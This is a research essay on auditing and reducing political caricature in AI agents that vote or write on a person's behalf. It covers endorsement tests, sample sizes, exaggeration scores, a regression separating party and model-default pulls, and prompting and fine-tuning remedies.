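The closest existing work to an endorsement test for models is *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were 1,208 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each answered three of 60 questions, on subjects such as guns, climate policy, religion and family, by writing a short statement of their own view. They then read answers from eight models and rated how far each answer represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").

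Participants also voted on whether they agreed with one another's statements, and the researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar views. A model's answer covered a group if the group's members rated it at least 4 on average. The model's score is the average share of groups covered. Gun control, for example, had six groups, so an answer that covered only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version weights each group by its size and would give the same answer about 0.66.

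The average score was 0.39, with individual models ranging from 0.35 to 0.41. Weighting groups by size raised the average to 0.48. A hypothetical answer that covered only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, which only DeepSeek V3 beat. So the models often failed to satisfy even the largest group.

The researchers say an average of 4 is hard to reach because people who share a view don't always agree about whether an answer represents it, especially in large groups. That disagreement is relevant to any endorsement test. Statements from the group's own members might not average 4 either. Participants voted on one another's statements but did not rate how well those statements represented them, so there is no human benchmark on the same scale.

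Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with the slant that Hall's judges perceived, using the seven models and 15 questions the two studies shared. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between representation and neutrality. With seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. But the researchers sensibly suggest that the pattern arises because a bland centrist answer can look neutral to everyone while leaving out what many of them think.

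They also tested whether a model could replace the human raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predicted ratings ranked the models in much the same order as people's did, with a correlation of 0.88. This seems more hopeful than Hall's remark to Harrison that AI cannot yet predict users' perceptions accurately. However, Gemini had seen each person's written view and some of their ratings of other answers to the same question. Model judges may therefore do better when they have evidence about a particular person than when they must guess how Republicans in general would react.

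The models in this study answered without adopting a persona. A Republican might give an answer a low rating because it ignored her view or because it caricatured it, and the rating scale doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Asking raters what was overstated and what was missing would make the method a test for caricature.

### How many judgements a test needs

Small tests are easy to pass, because a failure to detect a difference looks the same as the absence of one. Suppose judges see real and model-written statements in equal numbers and label each one real or fake. If they are guessing, they will be right half the time. With *n* independent judgements, the 95% margin of error around 50% is

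1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

With 200 judgements, the 95% margin of error around chance is about 7 percentage points, so any result between 43% and 57% is consistent with guessing. If judges could correctly identify 55% of the statements, a test of this size would still give a result in that range about seven times in ten.

To have an 80% chance of telling 55% from 50%, researchers need

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

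The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 0.05 is the difference between the two rates. Because the whole expression is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many judgements.

Judgements by the same person are not fully independent, since some readers are more trusting than others. If each reader judges *m* statements and the correlation between one reader's judgements is *r*, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With 16 statements per reader and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.75, which raises the 780 judgements to about 1,370 and would take 86 readers. Judgements of the same statement by different readers are also not fully independent, so a test needs many different statements as well.

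In Mastroianni's experiment, 746 readers made nearly 12,000 judgements, about half of them on statements presented as coming from the reader's own party. That half is large enough to give a margin of error of little more than one percentage point, before allowing for the fact that each reader made several judgements. GPT-4 made only 48 judgements, so its margin is 14 points, which is too wide to establish whether it did better or worse than people.

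An endorsement test needs more judgements because it compares two uncertain percentages. If Republicans would sign 60% of real statements and 55% of a model's, detecting the difference with the same reliability takes about 1,530 judgements of each kind of statement. Detecting a gap between 60% and 50% takes about 385 of each.

### A version for agents

Adherents would have to judge an agent's actions as well as its writing. Suppose Ruth's agent votes on proposals and answers consultations in her name for a month, and a panel of Republicans then reviews its work. Before seeing any of that work, each judge would read the proposals, say how they would have acted and mark which proposals they cared about most. Otherwise a well-written justification might persuade them that they would have done the same as the agent.

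The judges would then see a plain list of the agent's actions, including its votes, any deals it made and the sources it relied on. They would say which actions they endorsed, which went too far and what they would have done that the agent did not. They would read the letters only after that. Some of the lists would come from Republicans who had done the same month's work for themselves. Hiding which lists those were should be fairly easy, because a list of votes has no prose style that could reveal its author.

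The list should also include every consultation that the agent could have answered but didn't. If Ruth's agent answered eleven consultations on guns and none on drug prices, a judge who read the letters one by one might endorse them all, since each states a modest objection in reasonable language. But together the letters would portray a woman who thinks about little except guns. An ordinary ideological Turing test would not reveal this, because judges see only what somebody wrote.

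Such a test would be expensive, and splitting a month's work into many small judgements would not make it much cheaper. Forty votes by one agent with one persona all depend on the same understanding of one person, so the number of principals matters more than the number of votes. If panels approved the work of 14 out of 20 agents, the approval rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

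Most of the panel might also mark the vote by Ruth's agent for the emissions limit as a mistake, even if she would have voted for it herself. The panel can tell whether a Republican might plausibly have acted this way, but finding out whether Ruth would have requires comparing the agent's choices with her own.

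## Measuring caricature against the principal's own decisions

Cheng and colleagues produced the first scores for caricature in language models by comparing GPT-4's writing only with more of GPT-4's writing, without using any human decisions. They called their method CoMPosT, after the four things that define a simulation: its context, model, persona and topic. An auditor who can ask Ruth for her own decisions can measure caricature better, but no published study appears to have done this thoroughly for an agent at work. The existing evidence comes from simulated text and from simulated survey answers that researchers checked against the same people's real answers.

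### Comparing a model with itself

To score a conservative's comments on health, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write three sets of a hundred texts. One set contained forum comments on health by "a conservative person". The default-persona set contained comments on health by "a person", and the default-topic set contained comments by a conservative with no topic specified.

The individuation score measures whether the persona makes any difference to the text. A classifier learns from 80% of the texts to distinguish the conservative's comments on health from those of the default persona, "a person", and the score is its accuracy on the other 20%. Guessing would give 0.5. A persona that the classifier can't distinguish from the default can't be a caricature, because nothing sets it apart.

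The exaggeration score measures whether the persona crowds out the topic. The researchers found the words that were significantly more common in the default-topic set than in the default-persona set, and the reverse. In one comparison the conservative's words included "government", "values" and "traditional", while those for the topic, personal care, included "skincare" and "products". They turned each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, and drew an axis from the average topic word to the average persona word. Let *s* be the average similarity to this axis of the conservative's comments on the topic. Let *a* be the same figure for the default-persona texts and *b* for the default-topic texts. Then

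exaggeration = (*s* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

A score of 0 means the comments read like anyone's comments on health, and a score of 1 means they read like a conservative's comments on no particular topic.

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas. The classifier could distinguish all of them from the default, and in simulated interviews its accuracy exceeded 95% for each, so individuation could not be used to rank them. "Conservative" was among the five most exaggerated personas in both forum comments and interviews. In simulated tweets, Republicans scored higher for exaggeration than Democrats on average. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced the most exaggeration, and scores fell as topics became more specific. If that holds for agents, a consultation on one bus route should produce less caricature than an open invitation to comment on transport.

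The scores are at least repeatable. In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo and reproduced the original results with an average error of 0.06, compared with 0.23 for shuffled answers.

But CoMPosT lacks one of the three quantities in Perkins's definition of caricature. It compares a portrayal with a norm, the default persona, but not with the truth about the person, which in a caricature lies between the two. A portrayal with a high score could therefore be accurate, since some people do bring every subject back to politics. A seriously wrong portrayal could also score low. For example, Ruth's agent could write only about emissions and electricity bills, score close to 0, and still oppose the limit she supports.

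Cheng and colleagues found a case of this kind. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no set topic, it praised a new vacuum cleaner. Its texts for women also contained other stereotypes but scored low for caricature, probably because the method measured it by talk of vacuum cleaners. The researchers treat freedom from caricature as necessary but not sufficient for a good simulation.

Samples of Ruth's own letters would provide part of the missing baseline. If they scored 0.2 on the axis and her agent's letters scored 0.6, the agent would be exaggerating how political she sounds. The positions the agent attributes to her would still need to be checked separately against her decisions.

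### Why plain accuracy misleads

The obvious way to score an agent is by how close its decisions come to the principal's. The table uses invented numbers to show what this score can miss. Positions range from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). A position above 0 counts as a conservative vote and one below 0 as a liberal vote.

| | Taxes | Guns | Climate | Immigration | Health | Mean error | Votes matching Ruth's |
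|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | | |
| Her party's average | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 3 of 5 |
| The model's default | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.60 | 2 of 5 |
| Agent A | 2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 3 of 5 |
| Agent B | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.64 | 5 of 5 |

Agent A moves 60% of the way from Ruth's position to her party's average, and Agent B moves 40% of the way to the model's default. Their mean errors are close, but A votes against her on climate and health, while B always votes with her.

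Comparing votes alone is also misleading. B's votes all match hers, but its opposition to a tax rise is 60% weaker than hers, so in a bargain it might concede on taxes in return for very little.

Researchers often report accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the mean error to the length of the scale. By that measure, A scores 88% and B scores 89%, only 11 and 12 points more than an agent that answered 0 to everything, which would score 77%.

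Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, encountered this problem with real people. They built digital twins of Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared each twin with the person it was built from in 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to privacy. The twins in the table ran on GPT-4.1.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
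|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers hardly improved accuracy over the 14 facts, but they improved the correlation, which measures whether the twins put people in the right order. Suppose two people rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are each off by one point, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair has the order right.

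An auditor with only one principal can't test whether an agent ranks different people correctly. The auditor can still correlate the agent's decisions with the principal's across issues, but an agent can get a high correlation just by knowing which proposals nearly everybody likes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where a low average error often meant only that the model had stayed close to how people usually score.

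A score therefore needs a baseline. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 Americans in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, and a simulation given only a person's demographics was right 60.4%. Participants repeated their answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time.

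Some studies divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency, here 79.5%. The demographic simulation, at 60.4% accuracy, then scores 76%, but always guessing the most common answer, at 59.3%, scores 75%. Subtracting that baseline from both figures before dividing is less misleading. By that measure, the simulation covers about 5% of the distance from knowing nothing about the individual to matching the person's own consistency ((60.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)).

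### Separating the two pulls

A regression can measure the pull of the party line and the pull of the model's default separately. Suppose the agent's position on issue *i* is a weighted average of Ruth's position *pᵢ*, her party's average *rᵢ* and the model's default *dᵢ*:

*aᵢ* = (1 − α − β)*pᵢ* + α*rᵢ* + β*dᵢ*

Here α is the pull towards the party and β the pull towards the default. The remainder, 1 − α − β, is the weight on Ruth's own view. Subtracting *pᵢ* from both sides gives

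*aᵢ* − *pᵢ* = α(*rᵢ* − *pᵢ*) + β(*dᵢ* − *pᵢ*)

Write *y* for the agent's error on an issue, *x* for the distance from Ruth to her party and *z* for the distance from Ruth to the default. No real agent will fit the formula exactly, so the auditor chooses the α and β that minimise the sum of (*y* − α*x* − β*z*)² over all the issues. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

Σ*xy* = αΣ*x*² + βΣ*xz*

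Σ*zy* = αΣ*xz* + βΣ*z*²

Their solution is

α = (Σ*z*² · Σ*xy* − Σ*xz* · Σ*zy*) / (Σ*x*² · Σ*z*² − (Σ*xz*)²)

β = (Σ*x*² · Σ*zy* − Σ*xz* · Σ*xy*) / (Σ*x*² · Σ*z*² − (Σ*xz*)²)

In the illustration, *x* is (0, 1, 2.5, 0, 2.5) and *z* is (−3, −2, 0, −3, 0), so Σ*x*² = 13.5, Σ*z*² = 22 and Σ*xz* = −2. For agent A, Σ*xy* = 8.1 and Σ*zy* = −1.2, which gives α = 0.6 and β = 0. For agent B, the corresponding sums give α = 0 and β = 0.4.

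The method also works when an agent makes both errors. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, an agent would put Ruth at 0.9 on guns, which is almost exactly right because the two errors nearly cancel there. Its estimates on the other four issues would reveal the errors.

The estimates become unreliable when the party and the default lie close together. Let *c* = Σ*xz* / √(Σ*x*² · Σ*z*²). The margin of error on both coefficients grows by a factor of 1 / √(1 − *c*²). For Ruth, *c* is −0.12, which barely widens the margins. For a moderate Democrat whose party sits near a left-leaning default, *c* might be 0.95, which makes them 3.2 times as wide. In that case, running the same persona on a model with a different default might show whether the agent is being pulled toward the party or the default.

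Five issues are also far too few to estimate α. If the agent's answers scatter around the formula with a standard deviation of one point, agent A's α would be 0.6 with a margin of error of 0.87, which is consistent with no pull. Forty similar issues would cut the margin to about 0.2. If a principal agrees with her party on everything, *x* is always zero and α can't be estimated from any number of issues.

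Negative coefficients are a sign that the agent is caricaturing Ruth herself rather than her party. An agent that exaggerated each of her own positions by half, making her fiercer on taxes and also keener on the climate, would get α = −0.2 and β = −0.34.

Nobody seems to have fitted this regression to an agent, but Peng and colleagues made a cruder comparison of the distances. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with full personas were on average 0.132 from twins with only demographics, 0.175 from twins with no information, and 0.252 from the people they represented. They were closer to both the stereotype and the default than to the person. Some of the distance from the person is unavoidable, because people's answers vary by chance in ways no twin can predict.

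A simulation can also agree more with a simulation given no information about the person than with the person. Park and colleagues found this for their demographic simulations, which agreed with the uninformed simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations built from surveys and long interviews agreed with the uninformed simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

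### Asking the same question twice

Test-retest reliability is a measure of how far people, or personas, give the same answer when asked twice. Bang and colleagues calculate it for each question as

reliability = *V*between / (*V*between + *V*within)

*V*between is the variance of people's average answers, and *V*within is the variance of one person's answers when asked repeatedly, averaged across people. If *V*between is 2 and *V*within is 1, the reliability is 0.67, which is also the expected correlation between the two rounds of answers. For a single principal, a simpler measure is the share of decisions she makes the same way both times.

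Randomness in a model's answers can hide exaggeration because it weakens the correlations between them, just as survey error weakens the correlations between people's answers. If two questions are equally reliable, the measured correlation between them is roughly the correlation between people's settled views multiplied by that reliability. Suppose real voters' settled views on taxes and climate correlate at 0.3 and both questions have a reliability of 0.7. The measured correlation will be 0.21. It will also be 0.21 for a model whose simulated voters have an underlying correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.35. The simulation appears to match real voters, although it links the two issues twice as strongly as they do.

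Bang and colleagues saw this happen with Qwen. Backstories, instructions to avoid stereotypes and more random sampling all brought the correlations closer to the human ones, but the personas' reliability was 33% to 59% of the human level. When asked the same question twice, simulated respondents switched sides 15% to 18% of the time, compared with 8% for real people asked ten days apart. When the researchers forced these personas to answer consistently, most of the apparent improvement disappeared.

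The same thing can happen with one principal. An agent that always votes the party line gets all of Ruth's votes on climate and health wrong. If it instead decides half its votes by coin flip, it gets a quarter of those votes right, but also a quarter of her votes on taxes wrong. It now looks less partisan and more careless, but it still models her as a party-line voter. The auditor should put each question to the agent several times and score its average answer separately from its consistency.

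Inconsistency in Ruth's answers can make an accurate agent appear to caricature her. Her position appears on both sides of the regression, so a chance error in it creates a false pull. If her answers vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, an agent that knew her settled views perfectly would appear to move 15% of the way to her party and 10% of the way to the default. Calculating *y* from her first answers, and *x* and *z* from her second, removes this false pull, though it still tends to understate real ones.

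How often she repeats her own votes is a benchmark for an agent's accuracy, but an agent could exceed it. Suppose each of her votes departs from her settled view by chance with probability *q*. Two votes on the same proposal then agree with probability (1 − *q*)² + *q*², which is 80% when *q* is about 0.11. An agent that knew her settled view would match a single vote 89% of the time, compared with 80% for her own earlier vote.

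### An audit, step by step

The audit starts with Ruth voting on a set of real proposals and placing herself on the seven-point scale for each, before she reads anything the agent has written about them. The auditor keeps these answers out of her persona and checks it for near-duplicates. Park and colleagues checked 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped too much. If Ruth's persona contains a letter about the price of her prescriptions, a vote on a drug-price cap mostly tests the agent's reading comprehension. That is worth testing, but it should be scored separately from the issues on which the agent has to guess.

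About two weeks later, Ruth answers again without seeing her earlier answers. If she changes her mind about a decision, a mismatch is weak evidence about the agent, so those decisions also get a separate score.

The party-line baseline is essential. Its party averages should come from a survey of real supporters, because a model's guess at them may already be a caricature. Other baselines are the most popular answer among all voters, the same model with no persona, and the same model given only Ruth's party.

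The run with no persona also supplies the default for the regression, but the wording of its prompt matters. Fulay and colleagues measured defaults by asking whether a policy would benefit society as a whole. An agent that drafts or votes works under different instructions, so the auditor should keep those instructions and remove only the persona.

The auditor then scores the direction of the errors as well as their size. The regression does this for graded positions, and for plain votes the auditor can sort the decisions by who agrees with Ruth. Errors where she sides with her party against the default suggest dilution, and errors where she sides with the default against her party suggest caricature. Where both oppose her, an error can't be attributed to dilution or caricature. Agent A is right on all three decisions that test for dilution and wrong on both that test for caricature.

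The auditor needs to repeat all of this after a long task. They can put the same questions to a fresh copy of the agent and to a copy that has just finished a month's work, with its notes and memory intact. Kuroki and colleagues found that when GPT-4o-mini agents carried over their memories from a simulated social network, their scores changed on a standard test of cognitive biases. The largest changes included a rise in favouritism towards their own group. Memories of a simulated economy changed other biases. The test did not measure political views, but it shows that earlier work can affect how an agent answers unrelated questions.

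Ruth reviews the agent's reasons last, so that they can't influence her votes. Collecting a reason with every vote, as Fulay and colleagues did, takes almost no extra effort. Some agents may need firmer instructions to give reasons, since one in the Free Systems class gave no clear reason for its votes. Ruth says whether each reason is her own, one she could accept, or one she would refuse to sign. The auditor should mix in unlabelled reasons from a version of the agent given only her party. If she accepts those as often as the agent's, the agent's reasons contain little that is specific to her.

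### How many decisions it takes

For Ruth, about 120 decisions would be enough for the main comparisons. Suppose she departs from her party on 40 proposals in every hundred. Her agent catches 25 of those departures but wrongly invents 10 others, so it is right 75% of the time and the party-line baseline 60%. Only the decisions on which the two disagree help to tell them apart. Let *b* = 0.25 be the share where only the agent is right and *c* = 0.10 the share where only the baseline is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs

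*n* = [1.96 × √(*b* + *c*) + 0.84 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)]² / (*b* − *c*)² ≈ 120

With 120 graded positions like those in the illustration, the margin of error on α would be about 0.11. To detect a change after a long task, the auditor would need about 155 decisions if the task turned 15% of the agent's votes from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

This is a reasonable amount to ask of one person. Peng's participants took about 145 minutes to answer 500 questions, so 120 would take roughly 35 minutes at the same pace. Reading the proposals and completing the second round would take additional time.

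Loyal partisans are harder to audit because they rarely depart from their party's position. An auditor needs about 43 departures to estimate, to within 15 percentage points, the share that an agent catches. Ruth would reach that number in about 110 decisions, but a Republican who breaks with the party one time in ten would need about 430. The auditor could choose proposals on which that voter seems likely to dissent, but the overall match rate would then not describe the voter's ordinary votes.

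## Prompting and training agents to represent people faithfully

If an audit shows that Ruth's agent represents her as closer to the party line than she is, she or the developer has to correct it. The easiest remedies need no information about her, but the ones that work better need a couple of hours of her time or thousands of other people's survey answers. Researchers have tested almost all of these remedies on simulated survey respondents, so the evidence about agents that vote or write for somebody is mostly indirect.

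### Instructions and noise

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bang and colleagues added a reminder that real people often hold mixed views, with an instruction to answer as "this specific individual, not as a typical member of a group". The reminder alone did little. GPT-6.1-Sol's cross-issue correlation fell from 4.65 times the human level to 4.10. The gap between the parties narrowed more, from 2.23 times the human gap to 1.65, but the spread of opinion within each party, already too small, fell from 0.41 of the human level to 0.33. The model apparently gave everybody in a party much the same mixture of views, because the reminder doesn't specify which of the party's positions a particular person rejects.

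Another simple remedy, making the answers more random, hides the model's exaggeration without reducing it. A model chooses among possible answers according to probabilities, and a setting called temperature, *T*, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives Ruth a 70% chance of opposing a gun rule. At a temperature of 2, that chance falls to 60%, and the chance that she gives the same answer twice falls from 58% to 52%.

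Bang and colleagues tested this by removing the noise again. To calculate their main score, the correlation error, they take the difference between the simulated and human correlations for every pair of questions, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. On the Mechanical Turk survey, which has 91 pairs, two samples of real people differ by 1.10, or about 0.12 for a typical pair. Qwen's personas scored 1.52 with the reminder and 1.46 with a short life story. These errors look fairly low, but the personas gave unstable answers. The researchers then used what they call sharpening, setting the temperature far below 1 to make the personas about as consistent as people, and the errors rose to 2.24 and 2.29.

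### Departures that stay the same

The researchers' own method, Latent-Predisposition Personas, replaces the noise with lasting differences between people. It gives each persona a level of political engagement, priorities among six basic values, and a statement of where the person differs from others who share their politics.

One of their personas is a white man in his thirties with a college degree who calls himself a strong Democrat and a liberal. A standard persona would include only those details, but this one also includes that he rarely follows politics and forms his opinions issue by issue. Fairness and making his own choices are very important to him, while safety and personal success are not. Compared with most people who share his politics, he is somewhat more conservative on climate and veterans' care, noticeably more conservative on taxes, and noticeably more liberal on banks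 and infrastructure.

All of this is invented except the demographics, party and ideology. The method draws the invented details at random, but makes personas who follow politics less depart from their party more often, as Converse's account would suggest. The 40% of personas who rarely follow politics depart from their party in about four out of five policy areas, the 35% who follow it somewhat do so in about half, and the 25% who follow it closely never do.

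Sharpening then makes the persona give its most likely answer more consistently. At a temperature of 0.15, a 70% chance of an answer becomes more than 99%. The last step, calibration, adjusts the answers to each question until the totals match a real survey, either overall or within each party. It largely preserves the order of the personas from most liberal to most conservative.

With Qwen, the method brought the correlation error to 1.68, with reliability at 0.95 of the human level. Cross-issue correlation was 1.10 times the human level, close to the ratio of 1.06 between two human samples. In the fairest comparison, which holds reliability equal at 0.9 of the human level, the method's error was 1.65 and the best alternative's was 2.15.

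Much of the reduction in error came from the stated departures. Without them, the error rose to 1.85 on Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 on Gemma. Replacing all the invented political details with hobbies and daily routines gave an error of 2.10 on Qwen, so a longer prompt alone was not enough.

The method also made simulated people react less strongly to news stories. When real people read a story about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy, their views on related spending moved by 0.10 standard deviations. The views of Qwen's standard personas moved by 0.64, and those of the new personas by 0.39. That is still nearly four times the shift in real people, which matters for an agent that reads a one-sided briefing before it votes.

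Results on GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed. OpenAI doesn't expose the model's probabilities, so the researchers could not sharpen its answers. Calibrating only to overall totals gave an error of 2.47, compared with 3.91 without the method. When they calibrated within each party, the error was 2.22, which was worse than the 1.91 from the simple reminder. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each departure to every question in a policy area, which made correlations within an area about twice as strong as real ones.

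Ruth could replace the invented departures with her own, such as being noticeably more liberal than most Republicans on climate. GPT-6.1-Sol's mistake suggests that an agent might apply "more liberal on climate" too broadly. Ruth supports an emissions limit but might oppose a fuel tax, which the agent could wrongly assume she supports. She would also have to name every policy area, because departures do not carry over to areas the persona leaves out.

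### What an interview adds

A longer account of a person can include more of this detail. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) generated life stories for invented people by asking base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, up to ten open questions from an oral-history project. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. Stories in the longest set averaged about 2,100 words. The researchers matched each story to a real survey respondent with similar demographics and party.

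They then asked the personas what they thought of each party's members. Here the short personas understated partisanship. Real Democrats rated their own party 1.63 points better than Republicans rated it. Mistral Small produced a gap of 0.05 with only a list of demographic facts and 1.02 with the long stories. Kang and colleagues report that their stories brought the distribution of answers up to 87% closer to the human one, but the gains for Mistral Small on this survey were 54% for Democrats and 37% for Republicans.

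Consistency mattered as well as length. Filtering out contradictions cut the distance from human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans on a survey about how each party thinks the other views it.

The researchers also tried a method in which GPT-4o first read each story as a psychologist or a political scientist might and wrote down its reflections. The resulting gap between the parties was close to the real one, but the answers varied only about half as much as people's did. Perhaps reading as an expert led the model to treat each person as a type rather than an individual. But GPT-4o is also a different kind of model from the others in the study, so its training could equally be the cause.

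The best evidence on real people comes from Park and colleagues, who had an AI interview each participant for about two hours about their life story, family, work and opinions on current issues. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5.5 then correctly predicted a person's responses to survey questions whose answers it had not seen. The last column rescales accuracy so that guessing the most common answer scores 0% and matching the person's own consistency scores 100%.

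| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics, party and ideology | 60.4% | 5% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 39% |
| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% | 47% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% | 50% |
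| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The short paragraph, which is roughly what a user might type into an agent's settings, was nearly useless, while about twenty minutes of interview worked far better.

Interviews also weakened the party stereotype. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in simulations built from demographics, and 0.38 in those built from interviews and survey answers. Park and colleagues also compared each simulation with the person and with a stereotype, which was a simulation given only the person's age, gender, race, party and ideology. Simulations built from the short paragraph agreed more with the stereotype, by 15.6 percentage points, while those built from interviews and surveys agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points.

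In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park explains that interviews include "people's idiosyncrasies", so models rely less on generalisations about race. The same probably applies to generalisations about party. According to the study, interviews contain the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and provide a basis for inferring the answers to about another 40%.

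This seems to conflict with Nudo's experiment, in which thirty past tweets made models exaggerate. One likely reason for the difference is that the tweets all came from a collection about an election, whereas the interviewer asked everyone about a fixed range of subjects, including ones they would never post about. Ruth might tweet about the border every week but mention the price of her prescriptions only when somebody asks.

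Another possible reason is that the useful part of an interview is mostly information, while tweets also supply slogans and insults for the model to copy. The bullet-point summaries kept the facts but removed the person's way of speaking, and accuracy fell by less than a point. But the two studies used models of very different ages, and one measured the slant of written replies while the other measured survey answers. An agent given an interview might still write a letter to the council that is more heated than the person would write.

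Interviews did not help predict how participants behaved in games where they divided real money or chose whether to cooperate. Simulations built from interviews did no better than ones built from demographics, and neither kind beat guessing the average choice. This is a concern for agents that bargain, because an agent may learn from an interview what Ruth believes without learning what she would give up for it. The student in the Stanford class who asked for hard, controversial questions wanted something closer to a test of what people would give up.

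### Training on what people answered

Training can change how a model uses whatever a persona contains. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned four open models on 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, the model learned how the answers had split within each of 22 groups, such as Republicans or people living in the South. The training minimised

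loss = Σ *p*ₖ × ln(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ)

where *p*ₖ is the share of the group that gave answer *k* and *q*ₖ is the probability that the model assigns to it.

This loss penalizes caricature heavily. Suppose 60% of Republicans oppose a cap on drug prices. The loss is 0 if the model's estimate is 60%, 0.10 if it is 80%, and 1.18 if it is 99%. The last loss is so high because the model assigns only a 1% probability to an answer that 40% of Republicans give.

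On topics outside the training data, the fine-tuned models' predictions were 32% to 46% closer to the real splits than the best alternative. For the smallest version of Llama 2, the error fell from 0.196 to 0.105 for Republicans and from 0.172 to 0.099 for Democrats. Two samples of real partisans differ by about 0.02, so a large error remained. The improvement was nearly as large for groups left out of the training data, such as people over 65. Training on a quarter of the data gave about three quarters of the improvement.

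These are old models, but later work supports the general finding. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning moved the variety of answers towards the right level across four models and three surveys, whether a model started too uniform or too varied. Small samples may be enough for a narrow task. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), a model's guesses about where a defender had placed security measures clustered between 30% and 50% before fine-tuning, but spread out much as people's did after it was trained on a few human players.

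A model with accurate data on how Republicans split on drug prices still can't determine which side Ruth is on, but it could account for that uncertainty. An agent that estimates a 60% chance that she sides with the majority has good reason to ask her, while one that assumes she does will vote without asking.

Training works best when the prompt also includes a person's own account. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers and tested it on other participants. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, training raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. A version trained and tested with demographics alone reached 62.2%. However, both this model and the Brazilian models that learned from volunteers' choices between proposals were trained on other people's answers to the same questions used in testing. An agent facing a new proposal would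 not have that advantage.

The choice of training data also matters. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos trained three small models to hold one of five positions, from progressive left to conservative right. Their material included statements by 447 politicians, which GPT-4o rewrote in the first person with explicit words such as "support" and "oppose". The prompt described the model as "an entity with a strong and unwavering political ideology". An agent trained this way is likely to caricature Ruth, because politicians are more consistent than voters and the rewriting removed some of their hesitation.

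The researchers tested the models on whether they would co-sponsor 1,000 bills in Congress and compared the results with real members' records. With only a prompt, the models differed from the average member with the same position by about 1.3 standard deviations. Training reduced the gap to about 1.0. But with or without training, only seven of the fifteen combinations of model and position fell within one standard deviation, the paper's standard for a good match.

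Training also brought neighbouring positions closer together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompted Llama 3 put the progressive left at 0.11 and the ordinary left at 0.22, while the trained versions were at 0.26 and 0.28. So fine-tuning made some positions less extreme, but it also reduced distinctions that a principal on the left might care about.

### Why preference training loses variety

Developers usually follow fine-tuning with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) used a common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), to train Llama 3.1 to imitate professional philosophers, who disagree a great deal. Each pair contained a philosopher's real position and its opposite, such as accepting free will and rejecting it.

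The training improved the pattern of correlations between questions, but it made the simulated philosophers more alike. The average variance of answers to a question was 0.062 among real philosophers, 0.042 for Llama before training, and 0.028 after training.

The mathematics of DPO suggests why. Suppose a share *s* of the pairs prefers answer A to answer B, and nothing in the prompt indicates who prefers which. If training runs until it can't improve further,

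new odds of A over B = old odds × (*s* / (1 − *s*))^(1/*β*)

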